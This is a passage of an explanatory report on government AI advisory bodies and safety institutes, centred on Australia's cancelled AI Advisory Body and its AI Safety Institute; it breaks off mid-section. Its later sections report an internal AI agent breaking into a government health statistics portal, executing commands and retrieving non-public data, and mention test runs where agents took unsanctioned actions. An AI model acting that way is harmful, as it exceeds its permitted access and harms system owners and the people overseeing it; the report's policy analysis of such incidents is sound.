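# How governments design AI advisory bodies and AI safety institutes, and when their advice on guardrails is used

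## What AI advisory bodies and safety institutes do, and when advice is usable

AI advisory bodies are panels of outside specialists that advise governments on AI. AI safety institutes are government-funded organisations whose technical staff test AI models and study their risks. Neither can normally make a company do anything. Governments turn to them because a few companies hold much of the knowledge needed to set limits on AI, and few ministers or civil servants have the training to judge what those companies tell them. Governments have written some of the resulting advice into law. In other cases, a government announced a panel and never appointed its members, or changed a body's task after an election.

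Much of the advice concerns guardrails, the rules or safeguards that limit how companies build, release or use an AI system. One example is a duty to report accidents. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, attaches duties to "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The law identifies these models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Another guardrail is a duty to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed places that host no frontier developer and found that only the European Union binds model developers to such evaluation. A third is a government power to stop a release. Britain's government lacks this power, which the House of Commons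 Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists among ten gaps in the country's framework, along with mandatory incident reporting and evidence of safety before release.

### Four kinds of body

An expert group answers one assigned question and then disbands, while a standing advisory body remains available to government. A safety institute produces its own evidence, and a regulator can make firms comply.

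| Body | Members | Information | Powers | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group | Outside specialists, usually part-time | Published research, and what officials and witnesses choose to supply | None over firms | Fixed; ends with its report |
| Standing advisory body | Outside members, often on renewable terms | Much the same, with regular briefings from officials | None over firms | Open-ended, until government closes it or stops filling seats |
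| AI safety institute | Salaried technical staff | Its own test results, and unreleased models where developers agree | Usually none over firms | Open-ended, but dependent on its host organisation for money and staff rules |
| Regulator | Permanent officials, including inspectors and lawyers | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | Orders and penalties | As long as the law behind it stands |

A host organisation is the department, agency, laboratory or university that houses an institute. A regulator's statutory powers come from an act of parliament or congress, and a minister alone cannot withdraw them.

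Institutes differ from panels more in their access to information than in their expertise. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their central work was safety evaluation, in which staff give a model tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. This testing is most useful before release, when the developer can still change the model, but pre-deployment access is mostly voluntary and the developer may withdraw it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute cannot compel a company to share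 a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Some evaluation bodies are also regulators. The EU's AI Office, for example, regulates AI as well as evaluating general-purpose models and representing Europe at meetings of safety institutes. This combination is unusual. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body set up by governments in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

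### From panels to institutes

Governments set up advisory panels before they set up safety institutes. In 2018, the European Commission appointed a 52-member expert group and the US Congress created a commission on AI and national security. Britain and Canada set up standing advisory councils in 2019. These bodies wrote more about ethics, investment and national strategy than about the behaviour of particular models, and they had no laboratories for testing models.

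Britain provided the model for AI safety institutes. In April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute that same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. According to Araujo and colleagues, the UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. By October 2024 they counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or a similar body: the UK, the US, Japan, the EU, Singapore, France and Canada. An international network of these bodies began work that year. The AI Security Institute (2026), as the British body is now called, lists ten members, which are those seven plus Australia, Kenya and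 South Korea.

Governments have been dropping the word "safety" from the names of these bodies. The UK institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the institute's mandate within its first 15 months. In December 2025 the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

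In 2026 the debate in Britain shifted to whether testing without legal powers is enough. In October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The Commons committee called for statutory powers in November. In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. This is a real concern for any country that hosts no frontier developer, because a company that objects to mandatory inspection may be able to release its models elsewhere, which would leave the government with nothing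 to inspect.

### What makes advice usable

Advice is usable when it reaches a decision-maker in time, rests on adequate information and specifies who should do what. Usable advice may still go unused, because a minister can understand a sound recommendation and still prefer something else because of cost, party politics or pressure from industry. This distinction matters when judging a panel's design, since whoever sets up the panel has some control over whether its advice is usable but much less over whether the next government wants it.

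Environmental researchers have worked on this problem for decades, partly out of frustration that too much valuable knowledge "languishes in libraries, unused by society", as Clark, van Kerkhoff and colleagues write in *Crafting Usable Knowledge for Sustainable Development* (2016). David Cash and colleagues gave the most influential explanation in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They argued that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they make information salient, credible and legitimate at the same time.

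The definitions come from Cash, Clark and colleagues' *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), a working paper that most of the same researchers wrote a year earlier. Salient information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives while that choice is still open. Credible information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy, though people who cannot check it themselves tend to judge it by who took part and which organisations stand behind it. Legitimate information comes from a process that users regard as unbiased and fair to the interests at stake. All three are perceptions, so a state agency may trust a groundwater survey that local farmers dismiss. Each also has a threshold, and strength in two does not make up for failure in the third. *From regional climate models to usable information* builds on this by defining usable information as information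 that is sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate.

The evidence consists of a literature review, workshops with scientists and officials, and four groups of case studies. Water management in the American Great Plains offers the clearest contrast. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state managers told the scientists which questions they wanted a model of the aquifer to answer, such as how a cap on pumping would affect depletion. Federal hydrologists supplied the modelling and the peer review. A district manager and a county adviser, each answerable to local people as well as to the state or its university, carried messages between these groups. Several water districts in Texas had no such links. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping, but were held back because they lacked the information to choose between options or persuade landowners.

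Cash and colleagues found similar contrasts elsewhere. A centre in the Pacific, founded in 1994, worked with water managers and emergency officials on forecasts of El Niño, a periodic ocean warming that disrupts rainfall. Southern Africa had no equivalent go-between, and farmers there got forecasts late or could not interpret them. In Newfoundland, before the cod stocks collapsed, scientists estimated their size from the offshore fleet's catches and had no way to include inshore fishers' reports that catches were falling. Inshore fishers also distrusted the scientific committee because it was closely tied to the fisheries department, which they thought political. An AI safety institute inside a ministry could be distrusted for the same reason.

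The theory that salience, credibility and legitimacy make advice influential is more convincing as a list of ways advice can fail than as a guide to gaining influence. The cases behind it differ in many ways besides these three qualities, and they were not a random sample of scientific advice. The reasoning can also become circular, because an observer who knows that officials used a forecast will easily conclude that they thought it salient. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) describes the link from these qualities to influence as an assumption of the framework. Its interviews with 35 senior WHO staff also showed that the qualities can conflict, since including people with the power to act on a recommendation can endanger the independence of the science. Cash returned to the subject in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy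 in a Rapidly Shifting World* (Cash and Belloy, 2020), offering "tentative explorations" in the theory's favour.

### Five questions for any advisory body

Applied to bodies that advise on AI, the theory suggests five questions.

1. Did the government appoint the body in time?
2. Could the body see what it needed?
3. Did its advice name an actor, an action and a threshold?
4. Was a decision open that the advice could inform?
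5. Did anyone have to answer it?

Appointment comes first because a panel with no members cannot advise, and one that starts late may report after the decision. The choice of members also affects the panel's legitimacy. The staff whom Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed thought a committee was fully independent only if it was autonomous from those who convene or fund it, from its members' employers and from the institutions it advises. Few government panels on AI could meet all three conditions.

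An advisory body's access to evidence limits how credible its advice can be. A road safety panel can work from public accident statistics, but much of the evidence about a frontier model is in the developer's test results and the unreleased model itself. A panel without access to these has to rely on what companies publish.

An open decision might be a bill in drafting, a budget or a code of practice out for consultation. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had no such decision to inform. Its scientists did competent work, but on questions that held little interest for the governments that had signed the biodiversity convention, and those governments largely ignored it. A panel cannot always wait for a decision to open, however. Clark and colleagues note that knowledge that challenges existing institutions depends on coalitions to push for its adoption, which makes designing an advisory body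 partly political.

Cash and colleagues stressed that go-betweens should be accountable to both scientists and users, but they did not test a duty on governments to respond to advice. Such a duty requires the government to answer a recommendation, usually in public and by a deadline. The government can still refuse, but it is harder for it to stay silent, and its reasons go on record, where a parliament or a court can examine them.

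Whether advice is usable also depends on its wording. Advice to government should specify who must act, what they must do, and a threshold that shows when the duty applies and whether they have met it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a comparable test for answers about who controls frontier AI. Each answer should give a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has exercised or independently tested, or else admit that neither has happened.

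Suppose, for example, that two panels report to the same minister. One recommends that "AI should be safe and transparent". The other recommends that any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations should notify a national AI incident office within 72 hours each time it learns that the model has entered a computer system without the owner's permission.

In the sentence about safety and transparency, the panel does not specify who must act or what they must do. "AI" cannot carry out a duty, and the panel could mean developers, businesses that use their models, or the state. Transparency might mean publishing a brochure or handing over the training data. Without a threshold, nobody could show that a company had fallen short, and the minister can accept the recommendation in full without changing anything.

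The recommendation on incidents is specific enough for the minister to act on. Lawyers can draft a clause from it, and the finance ministry can estimate what the office would cost. Companies can object that 72 hours is too short to establish what happened, and the minister can settle on a week, or reject the recommendation and explain why. The recommendation could still be wrong, since the computing threshold might miss a dangerous smaller model, and its detail also makes it easier for opponents to attack.

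But officials can see the invented rule's faults and fix them. In July 2026 the UK institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events over ten runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. The rule would not have required the institute to report any of them, because it binds only companies that train models. An official who noticed this could extend the duty to anyone who tests a model.

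## Australia's AI Advisory Body: fifteen months of selection and no appointments

In May 2024 Australia's government promised a permanent AI Advisory Body. It shortlisted 12 people, then cancelled the body in August 2025 without appointing any of them. The public found out four months later, because a senator asked about it. In February 2026 the Senate obtained the government's internal emails about the body, so outsiders can follow the selection process from the advertisement to the cancellation, which is rare for an AI panel.

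### The Expert Group and the ten guardrails

The government planned the Advisory Body to succeed a temporary AI Expert Group, which Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, set up in February 2024. The group had 12 members from law, ethics and technology, according to AAP's *Budget reveals plans to generate AI rules, restrictions*. Under its terms of reference, quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group*, the group was to advise the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on "options for mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, and to finish by 30 June 2024. The terms also recorded the government's intention to set up a permanent body to give regulators and policymakers continuing access to technical and regulatory expertise.

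In September 2024 the department published ten proposed guardrails in a consultation paper, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. An organisation that developed or used a high-risk AI system would have had to:

1. set up and publish a process that makes someone accountable for complying with the rules;
2. run a risk management process to identify and reduce harms;
3. protect the system and control the quality and origin of its data;
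4. test the system, and monitor it once it is in use;
5. make sure that a human can oversee the system and intervene;
6. tell people when AI makes a decision about them, interacts with them or generates what they see;
7. give people affected by the system a way to challenge its use or its results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance;
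10. carry out a conformity assessment, which certifies that the system meets the guardrails.

The list specified who had to act and roughly what they had to do, but was much less definite about when the duties applied. The paper proposed classifying uses as high-risk according to principles, such as how severe and widespread the harm to people's rights, health or safety might be, but also asked whether a fixed list of uses would work better. It also proposed to cover general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody can foresee all their uses. The government had not yet chosen a legal route. It could amend existing laws one sector at a time, pass a framework law and adjust other laws to fit it, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

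A standing panel could have helped with these open questions, especially the boundary of "high-risk", which would need revision as models improved. But the department's consultation on them closed in October 2024, and the department did not have a shortlist for the Advisory Body until February 2025.

The opposition thought the process too slow. In *Labor continues its go slow approach to AI* (Fletcher and Coleman, 2024), two shadow ministers complained that seven months after setting up the Expert Group, the government had produced only "yet another discussion paper". The complaint is a reasonable one about the government, which had no bill after more than two years in office, but it is a little unfair to the group, because its task was to help develop options and the paper did contain options.

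### What the budget paid for

Husic's promise of a permanent body became a budget item on 14 May 2024. Press reports have since disagreed about its funding. Evans (2026), in *AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts* (ABC News), called it "the $21.6 million AI Advisory Body", while Information Age (2026), the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, described it as one part of a A$21.6 million package.

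The budget papers support the magazine's account. The Australian Government (2024) set aside A$21.6 million over four years for both "a reshaped National AI Centre" and the advisory body, both inside the industry department. The National AI Centre helps businesses adopt AI, and moving it into the department was the larger job. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* (2024) summarises the same measure, but spreads the money over five years. It lists the centre first and mentions the advisory body in one short sentence at the end. Neither document gives a separate figure for the body. A panel of a dozen part-time members would normally cost far less than A$21.6 million, so using that figure for the body alone probably overstates its budget several times over.

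The A$21.6 million was part of a A$39.9 million programme on safe and responsible AI. Of the rest, A$15.7 million was for analysis and policy coordination, including reviews of health, consumer and copyright law, and A$2.6 million was for national security risks. The home affairs and industry departments had to fund part of the total from their existing budgets.

The body's purpose is less clear than its cost. The Expert Group's terms of reference described a source of expertise for regulators and policymakers. AAP's *AI on a budget Aussie watchdog trails global peers* linked it to the development of the mandatory guardrails. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* that the government had promoted it as a way to help public agencies adopt new AI systems. The opposition saw it as a forum where business could talk to government about regulation. A single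 panel might do all of these jobs, but each would probably need different members, and no act of parliament set which job took priority. This gave a later minister considerable freedom to decide that the body was no longer needed.

### Nine months of selection and six months of silence

According to the dates in the ABC's report, the department took about nine months, from the May 2024 budget to February 2025, to produce a shortlist of experts. Nobody acted on the shortlist for the next six months. The 15 months that the ABC's headline gives for finding experts includes both periods.

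During the first nine months the department advertised the positions, ran a recruitment process, paid for enhanced due-diligence checks on candidates and asked an outside probity adviser whether the process was fair. In February 2025 Husic contacted 12 nominees and asked for the documents he needed to appoint them.

About 275 people applied. Reports give the number as 264, 270 or 275, mostly because they count different things. Information Age reported 275 applicants in total, from whom the department chose 12 nominees. Evans wrote of a field of 270, which looks like a rounded figure, and used 264 for the applicants who did not make the shortlist. Adding the 12 nominees to those 264 gives 276, one more than Information Age's total.

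The nominees then heard almost nothing until August. The government called an election on 28 March, which triggered the caretaker conventions. Under these, Australian governments avoid major decisions and significant appointments during a campaign. Husic had written to the nominees at least four weeks before the election was called, though it is not clear that the checks could have finished in that time. Labor won on 3 May. Husic lost his place in cabinet in a dispute over how many seats each party faction should hold, and Tim Ayres became industry minister in mid-May.

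Caretaker rules no longer applied while Ayres had the shortlist, so they cannot explain the delay or his decision not to proceed. He had the shortlist for about twelve weeks before his office told the department of the decision. Evans reported that one of Ayres's advisers emailed the department on 7 August to say that a brief on the Advisory Body had gone back the day before, and to ask when officials would be informing the candidates "of the minister's decision".

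The department proposed to notify the 12 nominees itself and have its contractor notify the other applicants. Ayres's office agreed to the department notifying the nominees but refused to have the others notified. If any of them enquired, the adviser wrote, "we can deal with them on a case-by-case basis". As a result, about 264 applicants got no answer.

The 12 nominees received an email assuring them that the decision not to go ahead with the body was "not a reflection on any individual or process undertaken to date". Officials received talking points in case anyone asked about it. To explain the decision, they were to say that the government had considered the appointments in light of the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and thought it prudent to look again at how it obtained expert advice. If asked why this had taken 15 months, they were to cite a "rigorous and comprehensive process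 to identify candidates". If asked about the cost, they were to say that the insights from the selection would be "valuable for shaping future consultations".

These answers are weak. The pace of change in AI was the original reason for a permanent panel, and a government that struggles to keep up with the technology has more use for outside specialists. The rigour of the selection explains the months up to February 2025 but not the six months after that. A department can gain insights from recruitment about who is willing to serve and what they know, but these are of limited use if it doesn't then consult them.

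The process cost A$188,337, or about A$15,700 for each nominee and A$685 for each applicant. That is not excessive for a national appointments round with background checks, and it is less than one per cent of the A$21.6 million package. The delay mattered more, because the government let the Expert Group lapse and had no outside AI panel to replace it while it was deciding whether to regulate AI at all.

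### How the cancellation became public

The government disclosed its August decision only when it answered questions that Jane Hume, an opposition senator, had put to the department. Startup Daily reported on 11 December that, according to the reply, "appointments to the AI advisory body will not proceed" and the department would rely on "existing mechanisms and targeted consultations" along with a new AI Safety Institute. Ministers had announced the institute, a branch of the same department, on 25 November, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). Some later accounts date the cancellation to late 2025 because the two pieces of news came out within weeks of each other, but according to the emails it happened in early August.

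On 3 February 2026 the Senate ordered the minister to hand over documents about the body by 5 pm on 25 February (Parliament of Australia, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2026). Such orders are one of the few ways an Australian opposition can obtain a minister's files, and they depend on the government lacking a majority in the upper house. The ABC published its account of the emails on 24 February. Without the order, the public record would have been only one sentence in reply to Senator Hume and a spokesperson's statement that "a more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the body.

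In November 2024, the Senate's select committee on AI recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. Governments have long undertaken to answer Senate committees within three months, a convention that amounts to a duty to respond. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the report, when it had already settled the main question.

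### The Productivity Commission's case for a pause

By then the government had also dropped the ten guardrails. The Productivity Commission, the government's standing adviser on economic policy, made the most influential argument against them in an interim report on data and digital technology, published in early August 2025.

The Commission reasoned that most harms from AI are versions of harms that existing law already covers, such as discrimination, unsafe products or misleading conduct. It therefore recommended that the government first review those laws for gaps, then fix the gaps with rules that apply whatever the technology, and write rules specific to AI only as a "last resort". The government should pause work on the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete. The Commission also saw an economic risk in getting this wrong, because it estimated, as Information Age reported,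 that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy and raise productivity by 4.3 per cent over a decade. *(Un)Harnessing AI* (barnoldlaw, 2025), a law blog post, interpreted the report as a proposal for "a looser regulatory framework", in keeping with the government's own enthusiasm for AI.

This is partly sensible. A hospital that uses AI to read scans already answers to health regulators, and a second set of duties could add paperwork without making patients safer. Reviewing existing law first is also a normal way to make policy.

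The A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI might contribute, and it doesn't show how much of that sum the guardrails would have cost. Careful firms already do several of the things the guardrails would have required (testing, record-keeping, telling people when they are dealing with a machine). The argument for relying on existing law is also weakest for general-purpose models, where the developer may be overseas and the harm may not fall under any one regulator. The Commission advised pausing the guardrails, not abandoning them, and it wanted a review of gaps. Such a review needs people who understand both the technology and the law, so the Commission's advice, read literally, was a reason to appoint the Advisory Body and give it the review as its first task.

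The timing of the interim report suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Commission persuaded Ayres to cancel the body. The report was public by 6 August, the day his office returned the brief, but officials would normally have prepared that brief days or weeks earlier. The talking points mention the Commission's inquiries only as one of the places where the government was gathering views, alongside a round of economic reform meetings. Most likely, the government was already moving away from new AI regulation and the Commission gave it a respectable argument for doing so.

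The Commission also had practical advantages. It had a statute, permanent staff and a formal request from the treasurer, so its report was ready while ministers were still deciding. The 12 nominees who might have argued the other side from inside government were waiting to hear whether they would be appointed.

### The case for in-house expertise, and the objections

Ayres's defence was that he could get good advice from his own officials. He had "no apprehensions" about the department's capacity to give him "frank and fearless advice", he told AAP, and he pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes also sit inside government departments. His spokesperson said the new institute would test and monitor AI and advise on gaps in the law "if and as they emerge", instead of relying "solely" on outside experts. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, added a more general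 argument, which Evans reported: the government did not want a single agency responsible for AI, and preferred to make every existing agency responsible for it within its own field. (In 2026 the government nonetheless decided to create an office to coordinate AI regulation, as reported in iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office*.)

Salaried staff can do things that a part-time panel cannot, most importantly test models. They are also available every day, and a minister can show them confidential material more easily. But the government's argument depends on the word "solely", and nobody had proposed to rely on outsiders alone. The department would have kept advising the minister with or without the Advisory Body. The government gave up a group of people whose careers did not depend on the department and who could disagree with it in public, which officials can't do even if they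 are frank with the minister in private.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales and a former member of the Expert Group, told ABC radio he was nervous that Australia would repeat the mistakes it had made with social media, "possibly on steroids", and would find in a couple of years that it had missed the chance to prevent harms. He objected mainly to the delay in regulating, and a standing panel mattered to him as part of getting rules in place early.

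The opposition objected for nearly the opposite reason. Alex Hawke, the shadow industry minister, called the decision "a kick in the teeth for the Australian business community" in *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI* (2025), and said it left companies "voiceless" while Ayres promised unions a seat at the "top table". On this account, the body was valuable because it would have given business a say over regulation, which many companies would have used to argue for less of it. Both men wanted the body, but each would have been disappointed by different advice.

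It is unclear how far business shared Hawke's anger. AAP's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (2025) reported that Microsoft, trade unions and academics welcomed the new institute. Microsoft had earlier suggested that Australia was falling behind countries with safety institutes, according to a press release on Medianet. The same release reported independent senator David Pocock's concern that Husic was creating temporary expert bodies without taking steps towards a lasting institute. So there was support for an institute before the government cancelled the panel, but none of it was an argument for having an institute instead of a panel.

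### Which cause was enough on its own

Four things went wrong between the budget and the cancellation: the department was slow to select members, Husic did not finish the appointments before the election, he then lost his job, and the government dropped the policy for which the body was most clearly needed. These problems were not equally important, and a government that wanted to avoid the same outcome would need to know which to fix.

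Slow selection alone could not have ended the body. Nine months is a long time, particularly as Husic had announced the 12 members of the Expert Group within weeks of deciding to have one. Open advertising and background checks account for some of the difference, and they make outsiders more likely to trust the panel, because the minister did not pick it from his contacts. If Husic had kept his job and his policy, he could have appointed the nominees in mid-2025, and the body would have started late, after the consultation on the guardrails.

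The unfinished appointments don't fully explain the cancellation either. Labor stayed in power, the money was in the budget and the department had its shortlist, so Ayres could have completed the appointments within weeks of taking office. But leaving them unsigned made the body very easy to cancel. Ayres only had to approve an email to nominees whose names the government had never announced, whereas if he had dismissed 12 sitting experts with public reputations, he would have had to explain himself to them and, very likely, to the press.

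Husic's departure comes closer to explaining why no one was appointed. No law required the government to have an Advisory Body, so its survival depended on whether the industry minister wanted it, and Husic's successor did not. But a successor who also wanted mandatory guardrails would have had a panel ready to appoint. Husic lost his place because of factional numbers, not AI policy, so his departure alone gave no particular reason to expect a reversal.

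The remaining explanation is the change of policy. How much it explains depends on the question, but it is enough to account for why Australia got no advice on guardrails that its government would use. Even if Husic had appointed all 12 nominees in February 2025, they would have had roughly six months, much of it taken up by an election, before giving their views on how to design mandatory guardrails to a government that no longer wanted such guardrails. The Expert Group's members were appointed quickly and had a clear task, and the department published ten guardrails, but the government still dropped the guardrails.

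The policy change does not fully explain why nobody was ever appointed. The body had other possible jobs, such as advising regulators and helping public agencies, and it might have carried on with those if it had already had members. It never formed because the policy changed before anyone had been appointed.

This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, the new minister and the new policy arrived together, so a single case cannot fully separate their effects. The government did not publicly set the guardrails aside until its National AI Plan of December 2025, four months after Ayres cancelled the body, and the link between the two decisions rests mostly on Evans's reporting and the sequence of events. Second, Ayres may simply have preferred in-house advice and would then have had reason to cancel the panel even if he had kept the guardrails. The August talking points count somewhat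 against this. According to press reports, they listed roundtables and public submissions for officials to mention as the government's sources of expertise, but not an institute, which suggests that the institute became the replacement only later.

A faster process would have helped with the part of the failure that the department controlled. The simplest remedy would have been to keep the Expert Group in office until the permanent members started. Its 12 members already knew the guardrails, and extending their terms would have required no recruitment. Walsh and his colleagues could then have responded to the Productivity Commission from inside government in August 2025, and Ayres would have had to decide whether to dismiss them.

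## Australia's AI Safety Institute: a branch of a government department

After cancelling its Advisory Body, the Australian government relied on a new AI Safety Institute for technical advice. The institute is a branch of the industry department, and officials planned for it to start testing models by the end of April 2026. Seven weeks after that date, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes health statistics. The institute did not hear about the break-in until September. In November the government promised to create a regulator with legal powers and to have the institute assess models independently.

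### One branch, four teams

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the institute's design in two submissions to ministers, from November 2025 and February 2026, which it later released under freedom of information. The institute belongs to the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, and its head holds a post in the lowest of the three grades of senior executive. It has four teams:

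- **Emerging AI Risks** tracks developments in AI, the risks they may bring and the harms they already cause.
- **Technical AI Safety Evaluation** tests advanced systems and does safety research, to learn what the systems can do and how they fail.
- **AI Risk Advisory** advises agencies and regulators on good practice, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- **AI Regulatory Engagement** handles requests and information passing between the institute and the rest of the public sector. It also tracks whether regulators and agencies act on the risks they are responsible for.

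Only one of the institute's four teams tests models. The others mostly gather information and share it across government, so the institute is as much a policy unit as a laboratory. It can track what regulators do about a risk, but it can't require them to act or even reply.

The February submission ruled out enforcement work, statutory powers and a public advisory service. In its advertisement for the institute's head, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that the institute was not a regulator or a statutory body, and that the job was not a statutory position. The public and industry were to get the institute's findings mainly through the National AI Centre, which already had the contacts. This is efficient, but the Centre exists to help businesses adopt AI, so it is an awkward choice to announce that a popular product is unsafe.

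The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 (an average of A$7.45 million a year) and A$7.9 million a year after that. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, Singapore's institute gets about A$11 million a year and Canada's about A$50 million over five years, while Britain allocated around A$460 million to its own in its 2025 spending review. The department offered research scientists and engineers between A$122,000 and A$173,000 a year, so the Australian institute could pay for a few dozen people at most, even if it spent nothing on computing. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* called for up to A$100 million a year. A much larger budget also had strong support at the AI Safety Forum, which the institute sponsors.

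According to a commentary on hey.paris, the institute also needs a basis in law, because the American institute depended on the president's discretion and lost its original mission when the president changed. The Australian institute faces the same risk, though probably less of it than the Advisory Body did, because it has permanent staff and continuing funds. A minister who wanted to close it would have to move or dismiss people who had already started work.

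### What specialists wanted

While the department was planning the institute, a charity called Good Ancestors polled 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy about what would attract them to it. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported the results in January. Ninety per cent said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker, and more than half said the same of a budget under A$10 million a year. The chance to build international connections was the most popular attraction, at 67.9 per cent. On the institute's mission, 58.2 per cent wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks, such as losing control of an advanced system, and broader harms, such as bias and loss of privacy. Another 30.6 per cent wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and 11.2 per cent on the broader harms.

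The department's design fits the majority view on the mission, because the institute monitors both frontier models and everyday harms. But even the continuing budget is about a fifth below the level at which most respondents said they would lose interest. The institute also hires under ordinary Australian public service procedures, which many respondents were presumably worried about.

The poll is weaker evidence than its percentages suggest. Good Ancestors is an advocacy group that puts about 80 per cent of its effort into AI safety, and its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) had already asked the Treasury for an institute costing between A$8 million and A$50 million a year. People who answer its surveys are likely to want a large institute. Hardly anyone would welcome an overly bureaucratic workplace, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't measure how many would refuse to work in a department.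 The answer on budgets is more useful because it is about a specific amount, although people who say in a survey that they would turn down a job might still accept it.

Employing the institute's staff as public servants also has advantages. They are bound by rules on security and conflicts of interest, which matter when they may handle intelligence or test a former employer's products. Ministers don't have to approve each appointment, so the institute could avoid a delay like the one that left the Advisory Body's nominees waiting six months.

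Officials expected recruitment and the purchase of computer systems to take several months, with a pause over the summer holidays. They were already monitoring risks and working with other countries' institutes, and planned to start testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. The ABC reported Kate Conroy's appointment to Australia's AI Safety Institute in May. It is unclear whether testing began on time. On its *About us* page, the institute describes in-house technical specialists and memorandums of understanding with frontier AI labs, but the completed tests it mentions are joint exercises with other countries.

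### The Medicare breach

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

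Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, created a small test file, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

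OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, at an address for security tip-offs from the public, and described a "security vulnerability". Staff there did not open the email until the next afternoon, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, as did the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major cyber incidents.

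The institute heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not yet documented what its agent had done. For at least 29 more, it had documented this but had not told Australia. For the last nine, others in the Australian government knew but the institute did not. A law requiring companies to report incidents within a few days of discovering them would have removed most of the 29-day delay, but only better monitoring by OpenAI could have shortened the earlier delay of up to 54 days.

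The institute could hardly have prevented the breach. It had no legal right to examine an agent that OpenAI was using internally, and testing the company's public models might not have revealed how a version without their safeguards would behave. Its absence from the first nine days of the response is harder to excuse. The institute had a team to manage the flow of information with other agencies, and it was the part of government best placed to recognise that this was more than an ordinary software flaw. But Services Australia handled the report it received as an ordinary vulnerability report.

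The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), came to a similar view of the response. It found that the government's processes were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for identifying a novel incident of this kind. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider policy implications early. An AI safety institute could have helped to settle that uncertainty if someone had contacted it.

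The cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, issued the alert *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. The institute was not the government's main public voice on the danger, which is consistent with the decision that it would not advise the public. The centre also had an established system for sending out warnings. As a result, few people outside government would have had much reason to notice the institute.

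### Why the government acted on the review at once

PM&C published the terms of its rapid review on 24 September. It led the review, working with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Signals Directorate, Services Australia and the institute. This was the institute's clearest role in the affair, though it is not possible to tell which recommendations, if any, came from its staff.

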